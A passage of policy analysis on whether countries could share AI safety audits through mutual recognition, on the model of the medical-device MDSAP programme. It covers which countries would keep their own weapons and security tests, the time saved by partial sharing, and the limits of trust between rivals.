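The United States and Britain would be the most likely to insist on their own weapons and security tests, because their government institutes already run such tests. China would almost certainly do the same. Close allies could run some of these tests together, as the American and British institutes have done, but they would probably not accept a certificate from a private laboratory in a third country.

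Even partial sharing could save a lot of work. Suppose ten countries each want an audit that takes 100 working days, including 30 for sensitive tests on weapons and security. Ten separate audits would take 1,000 days. If the countries shared the other 70 days and each did its own sensitive tests, the total would be 370. If only three countries did sensitive tests, the total would be 160, but the other seven would have to trust results from one of the three or go without those tests.

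Such a scheme would also be easier for a government to accept than a world inspectorate, because every MDSAP member can read the same report and reach a different decision. The FDA chairs the programme until 2028, even though the US administration rejects global governance of AI. Supporters could present an AI version to Washington as a way to spare American companies repeated audits abroad.

It would take years, though. Device regulators began designing MDSAP in 2012 and ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016. At that pace, an AI programme that began in 2027 would finish its pilot at the end of 2031. The device regulators also had the advantage of an established standard from the start.

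China belongs to neither scheme. The two schemes are good evidence that friendly countries can share routine assessments, and that they will accept each other's more thorough assessments when they write the tests together. They are much weaker evidence that rivals would accept results from each other's laboratories, even for basic tests.
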